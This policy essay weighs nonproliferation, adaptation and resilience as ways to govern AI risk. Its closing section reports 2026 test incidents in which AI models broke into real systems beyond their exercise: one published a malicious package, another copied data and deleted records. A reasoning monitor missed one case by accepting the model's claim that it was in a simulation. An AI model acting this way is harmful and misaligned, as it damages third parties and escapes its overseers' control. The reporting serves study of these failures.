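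Nine countries have nuclear weapons, eight decades after the first bomb. The most advanced AI is concentrated too. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023. But other developers catch up quickly. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by more than fourteen. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind since January 2026 on Epoch AI's general index. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months. The British AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

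Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that keeping enriched uranium scarce took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It worked as well as it did because bomb-makers cannot easily do without the material. AI's closest equivalent is chips. A model's weights, however, are only a file, and AISI describes the risk of misuse once a dangerous model's weights are public as "persistent and irreversible". Yet the White House's voluntary framework reportedly covers only closed models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

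Denying people weapons-grade uranium does them little harm, because ordinary power reactors do not need it. The nonproliferation treaty also promised help with civilian nuclear power to countries that renounced the bomb. An AI model that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who repair the software. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

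### How long denial lasts

Much of the disagreement about denial is about how long it can work. Toner distinguishes two aims that officials often conflate: tracking the most advanced systems, and keeping one fixed ability from terrorists, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The first requires watching only the largest and most expensive projects. The second gets harder every year, because the cost of reproducing an ability falls quickly once somebody has achieved it.

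Toner asks readers to imagine that a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the cost falls. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. Then they looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with a common training recipe, to see how much capability extra computation buys. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of the computation rose by one. Better algorithms, by their estimate, added another 0.297 units a year at the frontier. The yearly saving in computation is therefore:

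e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

If the cost of training falls at the same rate, then:

cost after *t* years = original cost ÷ 6^*t*

A capability that costs $100 million to train would cost about $2.8 million after two years and $0.5 million after three. A group with $1 million could afford it after about two years and seven months. At this rate, the eighteen months of "breakout time" that Gladstone wanted would shrink to three months within a year if the other side just kept the chips it already had.

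The result depends heavily on the rate of progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an older estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and adds that the computation a dollar buys grows by about 30% a year.

| Assumption | Yearly fall in cost | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 6-fold | $2.8 million | $0.5 million |
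| The same, with cheaper hardware | 7.8-fold | $1.6 million | $0.2 million |
| Older estimate for algorithms alone | 3-fold | $11 million | $3.7 million |
| Bottom of Ho and colleagues' range | None | $100 million | $100 million |
| Top of their range | 50-fold | $40,000 | $800 |

The last row is hard to believe. It comes from the LLaMA 3.1 family, which gave a much higher rate than the other two families for reasons Ho and colleagues could not explain. Without that family, the range would still be wide, from no improvement to about tenfold.

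The $0.5 million also covers only the computation for the final training run. A real project has to pay engineers, collect data and run experiments that fail, and its staff have to know the better methods, some of which companies keep secret. A small group would probably need much more money. The capability score averages many tests, so the cost of the particular skill a terrorist wants could fall faster or slower than the average. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs.

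Other omissions make denial look longer than it is. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate, although a developer can save money by distilling a better model. More importantly, nobody has to train a model that somebody else has published or that a thief has copied. The estimate implies that a small group would wait more than two years, but open-weight models match the hacking skills of closed ones after some months because a well-funded company, often Chinese, has paid for the training and given away the result. The length of denial therefore depends less on the price of computation than on what the second or third company to reach a capability decides to do with it. American export controls can slow such a company but cannot stop it from publishing its model.

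### Denying access or adapting to its spread

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published an unusually clear case for denial in 2025. His co-authors were Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the defence commission on AI. By Toner's account, their nonproliferation policy would have governments track advanced chips, developers guard their models' weights, and technical safeguards stop models from helping with attacks. The policy is aimed at terrorists and other malicious actors. For rivalry between great powers, the three men instead propose a form of deterrence in which each state can sabotage a rival's bid for dominance.

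The case for nonproliferation is that some people want to commit mass murder, advanced models could help them, existing defences cannot reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions. A government that accepts these premises has good reason to want controls that almost never fail. Toner largely accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion that governments must deny access indefinitely, because controls strict enough to deny everyone an ability that keeps getting cheaper would be invasive and would still fail.

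Toner's alternative is to use the delay between a frontier model showing a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". Governments could spend it screening orders of synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, preparing vaccines that work against many viruses, and helping power grid operators repair their systems. Toner says these are only sketches and that she is not an expert in either field. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed adaptation as a complement to controlling which systems people develop and how they spread, since such control becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. AISI now similarly calls the gap between closed and open models a "preparation time" for defenders.

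One objection is that preparation may take longer than the buffer lasts. Software companies can often repair a flaw within weeks, but four to seven months is very little time to replace the computers in a water plant, and less than most vaccines need. Toner concedes this. She does not "particularly like our chances" if several dangers arrive at once while AI is advancing very quickly. She also supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability, including keeping new frontier models closed for months or years. The dispute is therefore partly about the purpose of denial. The June 2026 order on covered models, under which selected defenders get a model early, looks more like an adaptation buffer than permanent denial.

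Toner has also noticed that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, turn out to want only a year or two of delay and to worry about AI takeover at least as much as misuse. She suspects that they talk about terrorists because that worry sounds more respectable, and calls misuse a "fig leaf". This rests on her own conversations, but it would help explain why people worried about loss of control accepted a description of the problem that mostly leaves it out. Controls on large numbers of advanced chips do little against a group that has only eight, but they could do more to limit how many organisations can build the most powerful systems, which is closer to what these advocates wanted.

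#### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan go further than Toner. Their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, proposed resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk, meaning the capacity to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. Their newer essay describes three features of what they call extraordinary intervention. It restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens companies other than those that would cause the harm, and bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be, and by that standard the June letter to Anthropic needed a very strong one.

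Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. Programs that automatically hunt for software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders ended up benefiting more than attackers, partly because they have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be painful, as when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading websites. For biology, they recommend controls on the later steps of an attack, such as obtaining DNA and equipment, which would also help against attackers who never use AI.

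Derek Thompson, the journalist they are answering, thinks AI differs from earlier technology because dangerous abilities can emerge that even its developers did not expect. Mythos gives this some support because it found flaws that older automated tools had missed, so the comparison with those tools may be too reassuring. But unexpected abilities are also a problem for a policy of denying access, because officials cannot restrict an ability that nobody has noticed, whereas a well-maintained hospital network is harder to attack by any method.

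Resilience requires Congress to spend money and many agencies, companies and local governments to work together, a weakness that Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. An official can restrict a model with one signature. It is hard to find an agency to take responsibility for resilience, as it was for AI risk in 2016. The Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws is an exception. But the federal cybersecurity agency was shrinking, and Congress had broken up Homeland Security's weapons office, which trained local responders.

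### The quarrel over the word "safety"

Khlaaf and West object instead to the government's own use of AI. Engineers who build reactors and weapons already had strict methods for judging whether a system was safe. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organisations borrowed those engineers' vocabulary, changed its meaning, and used the supposed race with China to speed up the military's adoption of AI.

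They take their standard from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the analysis of technological risk. Starr held that society, through its elected institutions, should decide how much risk to accept, and that engineers should then measure whether a machine stays within that limit. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk people accept in everyday life. Industry uses similar limits for individual protective systems. At the strictest of four levels, such a system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

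AI developers have no agreed limit of this kind. Khlaaf and West give several examples of what has replaced it:

- A "safety case" traditionally meant a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. AI companies apply the term to broad claims, for instance that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without a number or a definition.
- "Red-teaming" in computer security tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack. In AI it usually means trying to get harmful answers out of a model.
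- The Pentagon's Task Force Lima, set up to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence, tested broad capabilities. It ended with a new unit devoted to rapid experimentation.

Anthropic's nuclear classifier illustrates Khlaaf and West's point, because nobody had decided beforehand what failure rate would be acceptable. The classifier missed 5.2 per cent of the concerning prompts in its test, which would put it in the lowest of the four levels. The comparison is rough, because the levels apply to a complete protective system in normal operation and the classifier is one layer among several.

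A developer could fairly answer that the older methods do not fit every danger. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks because it happens fairly often, but there is no such record of models helping to start pandemics. It is also legitimate to test what a hostile user could get from a model, and Khlaaf and West agree that systematic safety thinking can improve such tests. Their argument is much stronger where a model does a defined job, such as selecting targets, because the military can specify the task and count the failures. They quote the Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and are not recommended for operational use.

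It is less clear that talk of catastrophic risk caused the lower standards. Military services wanted AI for their own reasons, and a vice president who dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" was hardly influenced by the people warning of catastrophe. Khlaaf and West would reply that he could dismiss safety this way only because the word had come to mean speculation about future machines, when it used to mean keeping power plants running. Trump's June memorandum requires AI in national security agencies to be reliable and controllable, but it does not specify how reliable it must be or who outside those agencies would check.

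### What the frame gained

The most valuable gain was legal power. Congress had passed no broad law on AI, so officials had few ways to act against a model they considered an unsafe product. If they described the model as a dangerous export, they could use a statute with criminal penalties. But their reasons then had to fit the statute, so officials who were worried about weak safeguards wrote a letter about foreign spies.

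Security offices also had access to secrets that testers sometimes need. This access was indispensable for assessing nuclear weapons risks, useful for hacking and much less important for biology.

The frame also appealed to both parties, at least when the hostile actor was China. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Toner says that "China bad" was one of the few things American politicians could agree on, so they could support export controls without settling what the controls were for. That helped get the chip rules adopted. But the lack of an agreed goal makes it hard to tell whether the controls are working, and it may have made it easier for the next administration to start approving exports of some of the same chips.

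Treating AI risk as nonproliferation also sped up the government's response. The White House responded to Mythos within weeks, while Congress was still debating. Since a frontier capability may stay limited to closed models for only half a year, a response that takes two years would do little to prevent misuse. But orders and private letters are easy to reverse, so the approach produced quick decisions more reliably than lasting ones.

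### What the frame lost

Loss of control was the risk the documents neglected most. The State Department dropped it from its calls for proposals, and the White House dropped it from its definition of a dangerous model. The nonproliferation frame is not solely to blame, because no office had been responsible for loss of control before the security agencies got involved, and Britain's institute kept working on it under a security name. But in the United States, the frame let officials say they were dealing with catastrophic AI risk when they were dealing with only part of it.

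Nonproliferation also covers accidents poorly, because it applies only when something passes from one party to another and so leaves out a company's own use of a model. Lawfare makes this criticism of the administration's whole approach, which focuses on the release of models although some of the most serious future risks might come from their use inside companies. The Center for AI Policy had feared this gap when Britain's institute put "security" in its name.

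The frame also treats the government as the guardian and someone else as the threat, so it is little help in identifying the government's own mistakes. Those mistakes also receive the least public scrutiny. Khlaaf and West point out that corporate secrecy hides how a model works and military classification hides how the armed forces use it, so outsiders may be unable to examine either.

The effect on cooperation with other countries is more mixed. Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators* argues that CAISI's instruction to secure American dominance of AI standards makes the future of the international network of institutes uncertain. The network has survived, and CAISI still publishes joint work with the British institute. The effect on cooperation with China depends on whom the controls are meant to stop. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state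 actors*, written by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue that has met since 2019, explores whether their governments could coordinate against misuse of AI by non-state actors. Both governments have reason to fear a terrorist attack with a virus. American policy has made that cooperation harder by using the same language, and often the same controls, against terrorists and China.

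A security frame could be broad enough to include accidents. RAND describes national competition in AI as five races, one of which is to manage large-scale risk, including accidents. On that view, a country that handles accidents badly loses some of the benefit of its technology. Officials who think mainly about national advantage could accept this argument, but no office has yet gained a new duty because of it.

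### The 2026 testing incidents

In the summer of 2026, several developers and testers disclosed that models had entered real computer systems during tests. These cases are the best check on how much the nonproliferation frame leaves out, because systems were harmed even though no hostile actor had acquired anything.

Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and later found a fourth, from January. In each, testers gave a Claude model a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. They told the model it had no internet access, but an error in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

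| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to reach a security company's database. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four separate runs, copying user data and deleting records. |
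| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it concluded that the internet was real. |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. |

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no sign that the models had hidden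 their actions or pursued any goal beyond the exercise.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the lower figure is hard to interpret.

Others emphasise the open connection. Ross McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, described OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face as a failure of containment more than an attack, and saw the same lesson in Anthropic's disclosure. Khlaaf, in press interviews listed by the AI Now Institute, calls the story of machines going rogue a distraction and says that AI companies often ignore safety practices established in other industries. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents.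 Isolation would not have prevented the one that the British institute reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which the model used to take unauthorised actions.

None of the American controls on access would have applied. Export rules govern what foreigners may receive, and the June order applies only shortly before a model reaches outside partners. Chip tracking would have shown only that an American company was using its own chips.

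Some tools of denial would still have helped. Anthropic found that the classifiers it had built to stop Fable 5's users from hacking would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. Testers had run the models without such safeguards, as is usual. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

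Governments never relied on nonproliferation alone to make nuclear energy safe. Inspectors who look for missing uranium do not check whether a reactor's cooling pumps work. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does that under separate powers. The people who applied the nuclear comparison to AI mostly adopted nonproliferation rather than safety inspection. For safety inspection, Anthropic has hired METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees about confidential matters. Its first agreement runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic must consent to any extension.
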